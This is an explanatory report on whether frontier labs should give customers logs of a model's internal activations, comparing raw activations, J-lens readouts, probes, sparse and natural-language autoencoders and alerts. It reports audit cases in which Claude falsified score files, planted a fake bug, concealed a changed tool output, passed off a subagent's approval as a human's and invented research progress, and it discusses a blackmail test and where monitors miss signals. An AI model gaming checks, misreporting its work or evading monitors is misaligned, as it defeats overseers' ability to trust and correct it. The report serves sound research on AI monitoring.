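# Should AI Labs Give Customers Records of a Model's Internal State?

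## What are labs being asked to share, and what can customers see now?

Internal-state telemetry is a running record, made for a customer, of what an AI model represents internally while it works on that customer's task. No frontier lab (a company that trains and sells access to the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google) has announced it as a product. On 13 July 2026, the security firm Mitiga published a blog post, *The Logs We've Never Had* (2026), asking Anthropic and every other frontier lab to provide it for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to read files, run code or change records in a company's systems. A business that runs an agent on a lab's model can log what the agent writes and does, but Mitiga wants a log of what the model computes before it acts.

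### What Mitiga asked for

Research that Anthropic had published a week earlier prompted the request. It described a small set of word-linked patterns inside Anthropic's Claude models, called the J-space, and a tool for reading them, called the J-lens. The J-lens lists words that the model is disposed to say now or later. In Anthropic's tests, the list included "injection" while Claude processed search results in which someone had planted hostile instructions, and "manipulation" while Claude typed false values into a score file.

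Mitiga proposed building security rules on readings like these. A rule could match "manipulation" against a file-write action, or raise an alarm when "injection" appears while an agent reads outside material. A company could screen an agent before giving it real credentials. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the agent had represented the data as false or had just received bad inputs.

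The firm left the form of the record open, listing raw J-lens readouts, signals derived from them, and finished alerts as options. It said it would accept whatever the labs could share within their limits on cost and intellectual property, as long as it came with a schema, a fixed format that other people's detection tools could rely on. A raw readout is a stream of words for every step of the model's work, while an alert is a single yes-or-no finding, so an objection to sharing readouts may not apply to alerts.

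Mitiga named three likely objections: that the feed would expose the model's intellectual property, that running the lens at scale would take too much computing power, and that attackers would study the feed to learn evasion. It wrote that each objection "deserves engineering work" but that none outweighs the alternative, in which agents act on company data while their intent stays unobservable. Mitiga did not estimate how serious any of the three problems would be or how many incidents the feed would catch, and its conclusion holds only if the feed reveals intent often enough to be useful.

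On that last point, the body of the post is more cautious than its conclusion. Mitiga conceded that the J-lens picks up only concepts that fit in a single token, that it approximates the model's workspace, and that it will produce false alarms. For example, "blackmail" may appear simply because an agent has understood a phishing report. Mitiga also conceded that a customer could not use the feed to block an individual harmful answer, because the internal state changes milliseconds before each piece of output and only the provider can act in that window. The customer could still interrupt an agent partway through a longer job by holding a pending action or revoking a credential.

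Mitiga has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells detection and response for cloud services and AI, which depends on logs that other companies choose to provide, so a lab that agreed would be supplying data for Mitiga's product. The post closes by saying that the firm intends to be ready to consume the feed on day one. Mitiga's experience with missing logs is still relevant, but its assurance that detection engineers have coped with "far noisier signals" is a vendor's estimate. Its co-founder Ariel Parnes repeated the case in August in an interview summarised in Techstrong TV's *Mitiga Sees J-Space as New AI Agent Telemetry* (2026), where he granted that the technique is still research and not yet a finished control for enterprises.

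### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token by running a forward pass, which OpenAI defines as "the computation that transforms inputs into next-token predictions". The pass runs through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers for every token and sends the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token. One of those tokens becomes the output, and the process repeats.

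A model is made up of weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same from one customer's request to the next. Activations are the numbers each layer produces for each token. They depend on the text the model is processing and exist only while it runs, unless somebody saves them.

The developer who blogs as mvyleteljr (2026) wanted to see what happened inside an open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) after someone had forced the word "evil" into the middle of its text. The developer ran the finished sequence of tokens through a copy of the model again, using a setting that saves the activations at every layer. Layer 16 alone produced 4,096 numbers per token, so a text of a thousand tokens would produce about four million numbers at that layer. A person can't interpret these numbers directly, so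 anyone who wants to use them needs a tool to translate or score them.

That replay required both the text and the weights. A customer of a closed model has only the text, sent and received through a programming interface (an API). The lab keeps the weights, and it or its cloud partner runs the servers where the computation happens. The activations exist only temporarily on those servers, and the customer can't log them. So the lab has to produce the record itself or let someone else run its weights.

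### What a customer can log today

Mitiga divides the existing evidence into what the agent says and what it does. The agent's statements are its outputs and, where the lab exposes it, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer). The record of its actions consists of tool calls, API activity, file writes and the rest of the audit trail. Customers are relatively well placed to check actions, because every consequential action has to pass through some tool or credential, where the business can put a checkpoint.

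Access to reasoning text is less consistent. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's testing and safeguards, that external interfaces do not expose the model's chain of thought. API users get summaries instead, but these can be missing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, found up to 80% of the summaries missing on long simulated cyberattack runs. AISI raised the problem because it had planned to use the summaries for its own monitoring, and it left open whether the same gaps would appear in ordinary deployment. If they do, a business that logs the summaries will have the least complete records for its longest jobs.

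Labs also share some of their own judgements. *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a feature OpenAI shipped on 4 June 2026 that lets customers request content-safety scores for both the user's input and the model's output in the same call that produces the answer. This saves a separate call to OpenAI's moderation service, but the scores grade text the customer already has and don't reveal anything about the model's internal state.

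OpenAI's misalignment alerts are much closer to what Mitiga wants, at least in form. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for signs that an agent has strayed from the user's instructions, such as by transferring sensitive data without authorisation or making unrequested destructive changes. Businesses can have the alerts sent to their own security systems. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains the procedure to developers. The customer registers a webhook, an address on its own server to which OpenAI sends automatic messages. The first message contains only an alert's identifier, and the customer then fetches the record.

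The record contains little detail. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists nine fields, most of which hold basic details: the alert's ID and time, the model, the request and response concerned, and whether OpenAI registered a block. One field gives the category, which can be potentially unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, or "other". Another gives a reason, but OpenAI derives it from the category, so it adds no information. In the sample record, it reads "Potentially unintended data access". The reason can even be empty for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's responses. The record has no score, quotation from the reasoning, or pointer to the moment when the trouble began.

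OpenAI acknowledges that its monitor can miss real problems and flag legitimate work, and that the alerts "do not provide a complete audit history". The monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the alert arrives. Coverage depends on how the customer connects. The monitor does not cover requests through the Chat Completions API. In the newer Responses API, conversations that preserve context between calls can trigger both an alert and an automatic stop. The developer documentation says requests without that context can trigger an alert but not an automatic stop, whereas OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists only the context-preserving requests as monitored. The system card matches the developer documentation, which is probably the better guide.

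The monitor examines the agent's chain of thought, its tool use, and the inputs and outputs of the conversation. Customers can therefore already receive findings based on reasoning they have no right to read in full, but they cannot receive findings that OpenAI describes as based on activations.

### What labs read for themselves

Mitiga wrote that only Anthropic has visibility into the J-space. That may well be true, but others also read models' activations more generally, and OpenAI does so as part of its live product.

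OpenAI introduced what it calls activation classifiers with two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. They monitor patterns in the model's activations while it generates an answer. If the patterns suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream of text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer; otherwise the text resumes. OpenAI reserves this pausing system for higher-risk uses. It also uses activation classifiers more broadly, in the first stage of a filter that scans all conversations for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics and sends flagged ones to a second model for judgement. Because activation patterns differ between models, OpenAI has to train and tune the classifiers separately for each one. It kept using the system with Astra.

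The GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in OpenAI's own set of difficult test cases. These figures are for the whole layered system, and OpenAI does not say how much the activation classifiers contributed.

These classifiers look for a person who is misusing the model, whereas Mitiga worries about an agent that has gone wrong, or that an attacker has hijacked, while its owner is using it properly. For that problem, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers that check the text of the model's reasoning and actions, not its activations. OpenAI could not meet Mitiga's request just by forwarding the output of its activation classifiers, because a customer would mostly learn that one of its own users had asked about something dangerous.

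Anthropic and Google have published research on the same family of tools. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to score one property from a model's activations. In the simplest version that Anthropic's alignment researchers describe, the probe averages the activations over all the tokens in a text, multiplies each number in the average by a learned weight, adds the products, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Probes are economical because they use activations the model has already computed, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers, points out.

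Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines probes with other classifiers to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no human tester found a universal jailbreak that consistently drew out detailed answers to all the target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers call the approach "production-ready", but that does not establish whether Claude uses it today. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected high-stakes interactions and latent deceptive intent, often sooner and with less computation than classifiers that work from text. The deceptive-intent result is closer to Mitiga's concern than anything in OpenAI's account of its live classifiers, but it comes from research, not a service customers can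 buy.

### Replies and new products since July

A limited search found no public reply to Mitiga from any lab and no pilot that gives customers a record based on activations. The labs' reasons, if they have settled on any, are unknown.

Labs have been working on related problems. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, before Mitiga's post, mentioned work with enterprise customers on "customer-operated safety controls" but didn't say what the controls would show. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across several interactions while keeping the promise not to retain customers' data. In that system, information would flow to OpenAI, which would receive a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic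 requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic's nearest offering is a service described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of a customer's traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. The window is particularly important for detecting stolen credentials because a stolen key produces requests that look ordinary one at a time, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. The service sends flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them, and the customer can keep the underlying logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys.

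Anthropic developed the service with more than a hundred customers, including the largest US banks. It does not charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. According to Anthropic, these customers complained about who holds the data and who may look at it. Anthropic planned to make the service broadly available in the autumn of 2026. The company describes the detection as analysis of traffic and does not mention activations.

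## What could a record of a model's internal state contain?

A lab that agreed to Mitiga's request could choose from seven kinds of content, ordered here from least to most processed: raw activations, J-lens scores for the model's whole vocabulary, the top few J-lens words, features from a sparse autoencoder, probe scores, sentences from a natural language autoencoder, and alerts. Processing discards information that a customer can't recover. For example, someone with the full J-lens scores can pick out the top words, but nobody can use an alert to reconstruct the scores behind it.

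### Raw activations

A log line of raw activations would contain the time, a token's position in the text, a layer number, and a list of thousands of numbers. In the models discussed here, that list is the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the current token's identity, and by the last, it is ready to be converted into next-token scores. Most tools for reading activations use the middle layers, which contain intermediate results that may not appear in either the input or the output.

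A customer could train its own probes on such a log, since training a probe requires only activations and labelled examples. The customer could not build a J-lens from the log alone, because computing one also requires the model's weights.

### How the J-lens turns activations into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) examines which words a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if one of the numbers in the middle of the model were slightly larger. It uses a Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry is the rate at which one number at the final layer changes as one number at the middle layer changes.

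A Jacobian from a single text mixes two things: the model's general tendency to put a concept into words, and the use it happens to make of that concept in that text. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers average over many texts. For each layer they calculate:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at the chosen layer for the token at position t, and h_final(t′) is the final-layer activation at position t′. The average covers every starting position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material like the model's training data. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the team measured the effect at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.) The result is one square matrix per layer. The lab computes it once for each model and can then apply it to any activation h from that layer:

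lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Multiplying the middle-layer activation h by J converts it into the coordinates of the final layer. The norm step then rescales the result, as the model normally does before producing output. The model's output matrix, W, gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts those scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation makes the model more likely to say, on average across contexts.

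An older method, the logit lens, reads the middle layer by applying W to h without J. This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates, which works well near the end of the model but badly before it. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" through the layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" earlier on. Gurnee and colleagues still consider it useful, and it captures much of the same content as the J-lens.

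They thought less of the tuned lens, which also uses a matrix for each layer but trains it to predict the model's final output. On the Mars question, it gave "red" from early on and ranked "Mars" lower. A tuned-lens log would therefore tend to repeat what the customer can already read in the output.

The J-lens formula produces the full-vocabulary form of the record. Each log line covers one position and one layer, and lists a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The top-words form keeps only the few highest-scoring tokens. A customer interested in one word could receive a concept score, which is a single number per token of text. To compute it, the lab multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the word's J-lens vector (its row in the matrix W · J) and adds up the products. Gurnee and colleagues use this score to check whether a concept passes a threshold.

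Any of these records would also require choosing which layers to include. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. Meaningful content appears between about 38% and 92% of the way through, and after that the lens mainly shows the next output token.

### What the J-lens leaves out

The J-lens has a vector for every token in the vocabulary, but only a few are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. They chose that limit because about 25 vectors were active above chance in the median case. Together, those vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives these figures as a few dozen concepts and less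 than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

A J-lens log may capture more than a tenth of what matters, because variance measures the size of a signal and is a poor guide to its importance. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space contents, Claude still classified text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Customers whose agents work through unfamiliar problems may therefore most want a record of the small part that the J-lens reads.

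Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. The researchers gave Claude long lists of words and checked which ones the lens could find at each comma. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". With lists of unrelated words, it contained only about six of the words read so far, and only one or two at any single layer. A log of top words would therefore contain clusters of associated words, including some that appear nowhere in the text. A rule that searches for one alarming word could match a word that is only associated with the text.

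A word's absence from the readout is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the information. In one test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to supply the word, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the readout. The label appeared only when the researchers asked for the part of speech, although the model had used the information both times. Gurnee and colleagues think that well-practised behaviour can run outside the J-space in this way, possibly including harmful behaviour that training has reinforced often enough. They therefore do not claim that reading the J-space would be enough for monitoring.

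A more mundane problem is that each J-lens vector belongs to one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries that a reader has to connect. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", so a detection rule for it would have to match a word that usually refers to a colour. The list also doesn't show how its entries relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" fit together easily, but "send", "file" and "wrong" could describe an agent that objects to sending a file or one that is about to send the wrong file. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

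The researchers have tried two ways around the single-token limit. The template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers average the activations at the point where the word would come next. They then statistically correct the average for what all the passages have in common and use the result as the word's vector. This lens can show "blackmail" as a whole word, but it sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and some irrelevant words appear for a large share of texts. The oracle lens uses two additional trained models to produce short phrases, such as "blackmail him by revealing". It takes far more resources to build, and the researchers have tested it only on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

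### A replication on another company's model

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He describes the results in his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Anthropic also gave him an advance draft. He and two junior researchers built their lens from 25 texts instead of 1,000, which Anthropic's own tests suggest reduces accuracy only slightly.

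Nanda considers the core claims replicated, though the detailed results were mixed. Swapping one J-lens word for another had a weak effect on what Qwen reported. The lens recovered the hidden steps in tests on translation and typing errors. The results were less convincing on questions that required chaining two facts, where swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he attributes to possible mistakes by his team or to Qwen being a weaker model. The replication makes it unlikely that the J-space is unique to Claude, but it does not show that J-lens logs from different companies' models would be equally informative.

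Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and to miss important things, and he would not be surprised if it were no help in a given investigation. He finds it clearly useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour but less useful for confirming them, and he wants more data on its reliability. The prompt-injection case impressed him because he would not have thought of that explanation on first reading the transcript. An investigator who has a suspicious transcript and time to check other evidence can tolerate a false lead, but a detection rule that runs on every agent step, as Mitiga proposes, has to handle all the false positives. Nobody has yet published the false positive rate.

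Even if two labs used the fixed schema Mitiga wants, their J-lens records could contain different words for the same internal state. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. Nanda's team found several that mean roughly "what does this mean?" and tended to appear when the model processed ambiguous sentences. Nanda suspects that other models have a similar internal signal but no single token for it.

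### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns in a model's activations. Its encoder converts an activation into a long list of feature strengths, almost all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each active feature's strength by that feature's learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training penalises the network for rebuilding the activation badly and for using too many features at once. Because only a few features can be active, each one tends to represent a recurring pattern, which nobody has to specify in advance. The features have no names at first, so a person or another model examines the texts that activate each one most strongly and writes a label, such as "email addresses". A log line would list the active features at one token, with their labels and strengths.

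These labels can cover ideas that have no single-token name, so the record could contain more than a J-lens readout. It would also contain more clutter. Only a small fraction of the features that Gurnee and colleagues examined aligned with the J-space, and most of the rest involved grammar and bookkeeping. Nanda expects sparse autoencoders to capture more of the important concepts than the J-lens, but also many more unimportant ones.

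The dictionary can also have gaps. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in an automated grader, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting the grader, so a customer reading a log of its features would have seen the chocolate but not the reason the model added it.

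### Probe scores

A probe scores one property that somebody has chosen beforehand. This formula gives the simple version introduced earlier:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant that shifts the result up or down, and σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 3.5 gives about 0.97. A running record would more naturally score each token separately than average over a whole text first, so the score could rise partway through a web page. A log line would contain the token's position, the name of the property and the score.

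To train a probe for prompt injection, a lab collects and labels examples with and without planted instructions. It runs the model on each example and saves the activations from a chosen layer. Logistic regression, a standard procedure, then adjusts w and b so that examples with injections score high and the others score low, penalizing confident mistakes most heavily. The model's own weights don't change. The lab holds back some examples to check whether the probe works on text it was not trained on.

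Someone has to set a threshold to turn the score into a decision. Labs usually do this by running the probe on a large sample of harmless traffic and choosing a threshold that flags an acceptable share of it. If a lab accepts a false positive rate of one in a thousand, a company whose agents take 100,000 harmless steps a day should expect about 100 false alarms a day. A higher threshold reduces that number but misses more real attacks. The right balance depends on how many alarms a customer's staff can investigate, which is a reason to send customers the scores and let them choose their own thresholds.

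Researchers must choose the property each probe detects, so a log of probe scores cannot show a problem nobody trained a probe to find. Gurnee and colleagues add that a probe can detect information the model encodes but does not use. A J-lens concept score uses nearly the same arithmetic, but its weights come from measured effects on the model's output. It therefore needs no labelled examples and is more closely tied to what the model may do.

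### Sentences from natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose, using two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor then tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original and improves the reconstructor at the same time. To keep the descriptions from turning into a private code, the researchers first train both models on summaries of ordinary text, then discourage the verbalizer from moving too far from that style. The trained systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

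A log line would be a short passage attached to one token. This form of the record is the easiest to read. During a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, one description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In the study of the model that exploited its grader, the descriptions also contained the underlying idea that the sparse autoencoder had not revealed, but only when they came from a layer near the middle of the model. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them.

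The verbalizer's descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared descriptions with the texts the model had been reading and found a substantial rate of false claims, which did not fall as training continued. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a specific chronicle that was not in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the text. They had nothing to compare with claims about what the model believes or intends, which are the claims Mitiga's investigators would want to use. The verbalizer also samples its words at random, as chatbots usually do, so it can describe the same activation differently on a second run, which is a problem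 for a record meant to serve as evidence after an incident.

### Alerts

An alert is a notice that a test came out positive. The test might be a probe score above a threshold, a rule that matches J-lens words, or another model's judgement of a description. A log line could look much like OpenAI's current misalignment alerts, with a time, an identifier and a category, but the evidence would come from activations instead of text. The customer would not have to interpret anything, but also could not adjust the threshold or tell a borderline case from an obvious one. The alert would be wrong whenever the method that produced it was wrong, and the customer would have to rely on the lab for the error rates.

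### One agent step in seven forms

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare prices from several suppliers. The agent opens a web page that contains a hidden instruction to email the company's customer list to an outside address. The table shows what each record might contain at the last token of that instruction. The numbers, feature labels and description are fictional.

| Form of the record | What the log line might contain |
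|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.12, −1.87, 0.04, 2.31, and thousands more numbers |
| Full J-lens scores | fake 0.09, injection 0.07, false 0.05, and so on down to invoice 0.00002 and every other token in the vocabulary |
| Top J-lens words | fake, injection, false, prompt, fraud |
| Sparse autoencoder features | "instructions inside retrieved text" 7.3; "email addresses" 4.1 |
| Probe score | prompt injection 0.97 |
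| Natural language autoencoder | "Supplier web page with an embedded request to send customer data. The assistant suspects the request is not from the user." |
| Alert | possible prompt injection: yes |

The J-lens words come from the real test on planted search results mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 had looked up recent interpretability research, and the fabricated results claimed that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. At one point in those results, the lens gave "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". The planted text was false news, not a command to send data, so a hidden command might produce different words.

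None of the seven lines shows what the agent did next. Opus 4.5 did not repeat the planted claims, but it then reported interpretability progress that it had made up. A customer with the J-lens log would have known that the model had registered an injection, but would have needed the output to discover the invented report. The meaning of the probe score also depends on the labels used in training. If the lab labelled pages by whether they contained planted instructions, a score of 0.97 describes the page. To estimate whether the agent is about to obey, the lab would have to train a different probe on examples of agents that obeyed and agents that didn't.

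The table also makes the problem look easier than it is because it starts at the right token. A web page may contain thousands of tokens, and the signal may be present at only a few. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had this problem when they sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude's responses in the blackmail test. Awareness of being tested appeared less often in their descriptions of those tokens than in Claude's written reasoning. Claude's statement of it took up a small part of a long response, and even descriptions of the tokens next to it did not mention a test.

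## Would it tell customers anything their existing logs do not?

Anthropic's case for reading the J-space rests on transcripts in which the J-lens listed revealing words while Claude's text disclosed little or nothing. But a customer's logs also contain tool calls and file writes, which can expose misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the text. An internal record is worth having only if it shows something those logs don't, or shows it sooner or more cheaply.

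### Anthropic's misbehaviour cases

The falsified scores come from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Claude was supposed to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "manipulation" appeared on a fragment of a field name while Claude was writing the false values. "Realistic" appeared in the sentence where Claude decided to make the edit, probably because the false numbers were meant to look plausible.

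A customer's file log would contain that edit. An agent assigned to improve a system has little reason to write to the system's score file, so a rule protecting the file would catch the edit without using the model's internal state. The J-lens would add more if the agent were allowed to update the file but wrote false values.

Three other cases from the audit are similar. In one, Claude failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared on the verb "add" before Claude had written any word connected with deception. In another, it replaced a tool's incorrect output with the right value and didn't mention the change. In the last, it had a subagent (a second agent working under it) approve an action, then used the approval as if a human had given it. Ordinary logs contain evidence of each case, such as the planted code or the real sender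 of the approval, but somebody has to think to look for each kind of evidence. A single list of deception-related words might point to several of them.

Gurnee and colleagues selected these transcripts as case studies. They do not report how often the lens shows nothing when the model misbehaves, or how often it shows the same words when the model is honest. The earlier example with planted search results is also a single transcript, so it provides neither rate.

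The blackmail test involved many more runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access to a company's email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Claude down that day. Claude never attempted blackmail in 30 runs of each of six versions of the prompt. When the researchers removed the J-lens patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This is good evidence that the patterns affect behaviour, but the test didn't measure how well they predict it.

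Without the removal, Claude behaved well in every run. But in the transcript shown in the paper, the readout contained "leverage", "threatening" and "murder" before Claude had written anything, so a rule that matched those words would have given a customer a false alarm. The more reassuring finding was that Claude knew the situation was staged. Customers could often have learned this without the lens, because Claude said so in its written reasoning in 71% of the runs.

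The test of a model trained to cheat comes closest to measuring detection because it includes a comparison group. The model had learned to exploit flaws in coding tests and then began to misbehave more widely, including by writing subtly sabotaged code. The researchers gave 40 ordinary coding prompts to three versions of it from different stages of training, and to a baseline model without that training. Words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" often reached the top ten in the three altered versions and almost never did in the baseline.

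The researchers counted these words but did not turn the counts into an alarm with a threshold. The sample is also too small to establish a low false positive rate. Even 40 harmless prompts with no alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The signal was strongest when the researchers forced the answer to begin with "I", and weaker over the first 20 tokens that the model wrote freely, which is the part a production log would contain. It also appeared in a version that had trained on documents describing the cheats but had not yet been rewarded for using them. The words may therefore appear because a model has learned about cheating, whether or not it cheats.

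Anthropic says it is optimistic that the J-lens can catch problems that its other monitoring would miss. The cases make that plausible, but a customer can't tell from them how often it would happen.

### Two studies closer to a customer's work

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. The probes read a separate, small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes the same messages alongside the model that answers the user. The figures in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* come from the vendor, Goodfire, an interpretability company that built the system with Rakuten.

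The best probe achieved an F1 score of 96%. F1 combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The same Llama model scored 51% when asked to identify the personal data itself. Llama's activations evidently contain a lot of information that the prompt did not draw out.

The information was also in the text. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, which read only the messages, performed about as well as the probe, at roughly 10 and 500 times the cost. Goodfire also trained a text classifier, smaller than Llama, for this task. It found as many complete items as the probe did, and more when partial matches counted. The probe therefore gave Rakuten a cheaper detector that is easy to extend to new categories. Rakuten also didn't need a frontier lab's cooperation, because anyone can download Llama's weights.

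*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) is closer to Mitiga's concern. Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays, trained probes on sparse autoencoder features from two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. The probes read each model's state just before an agent's next action. One predicted whether the step required a tool, and was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. The other predicted whether the coming tool call was low, medium or high risk, and was right 90.3% and 88.5% of the time.

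The risk figures are less impressive than they look because most of the calls were low-risk lookups. A program that always answered "low" would have scored about 88.8% and 86.7% on the same examples. The GPT-OSS probe recognised 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and wrongly labelled 20 safer calls as high-risk. The researchers used groups of keywords to assign the correct risk levels, so a customer could apply similar keywords to the tool call itself, after the agent requests it but before any software carries it out.

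The tool-need probe is more likely to add something, because logs do not record the calls an agent fails to make. In a replay of 760 episodes, GPT-OSS skipped 34.2% of the calls it should have made, and the probe flagged roughly three-quarters of those omissions. But on the main test, where about half the steps required a tool, it also flagged 225 of the 966 steps that needed no tool, so a customer who investigated every flag would waste a lot of time.

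Tatsat and Shater did not measure how well a monitor could make the same predictions from the text. They compared their probes with simpler ones trained on raw activations, and the simpler ones were more accurate on held-out examples. They still preferred the sparse autoencoder because an auditor can inspect which features contributed to a warning. That is a reasonable argument for one form of internal record over another, but it does not show whether a customer needs either.

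### Innocent reasons for a suspicious reading

Mitiga acknowledged that an agent may represent "blackmail" because it has understood a phishing report. Anthropic's cases contain a similar problem. In one, Claude silently corrected a tool's output, but "hiding" appeared before the incorrect output had come back, when Claude had nothing to hide yet. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to Claude's instructions, which described its tool calls as private.

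A company's instructions could cause false alarms in other ways. When the researchers told Claude to play a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked highly at the start of its turn. Many companies give their customer-service agents a name and a personality, so a rule that flags signs of pretence might fire on ordinary replies. In another test, they told Claude not to think about a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence. Across 40 concepts, the forbidden one was among the top five words in nearly every trial. An instruction never to manipulate customers might therefore put "manipulation" in the record of an agent that is obeying it.

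Probes have a related weakness, since they may pick up clues already visible in the text. The features that contributed most to Tatsat and Shater's tool-need predictions had labels such as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". For Gemma, the main features behind the risk predictions concerned passwords and logins. The researchers think the risk probe uses cues from the surrounding context. Customers could already run a text classifier, which could use many of the same cues.

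A probe can also learn the wrong property. If the true answer determines the answer the model is supposed to give in every training example, a probe that tracks the prescribed answer will look as good as one that tracks the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes this failure and a remedy. Adding labelled examples from a setting where the true answer did not determine the prescribed one allowed a new probe to recover the truth perfectly in the main test. The activations had contained the information throughout, but the original training examples did not distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer.

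Probes transfer unevenly to new tasks. When Tatsat and Shater tested their probes on a second benchmark without retraining, the tool-need probe still agreed with the correct answer 87.7% of the time for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The risk probe transferred less well, and they concluded that a new set of tools requires new thresholds. When a team at Rakuten switched from synthetic messages to real ones, probes on raw activations lost much more accuracy than probes on sparse autoencoder features. Tatsat and Shater found the opposite ranking on familiar data. Every business connects its agents to different tools, so a lab that sold one probe to all its customers would face this problem repeatedly.

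### Probes against monitors that read text

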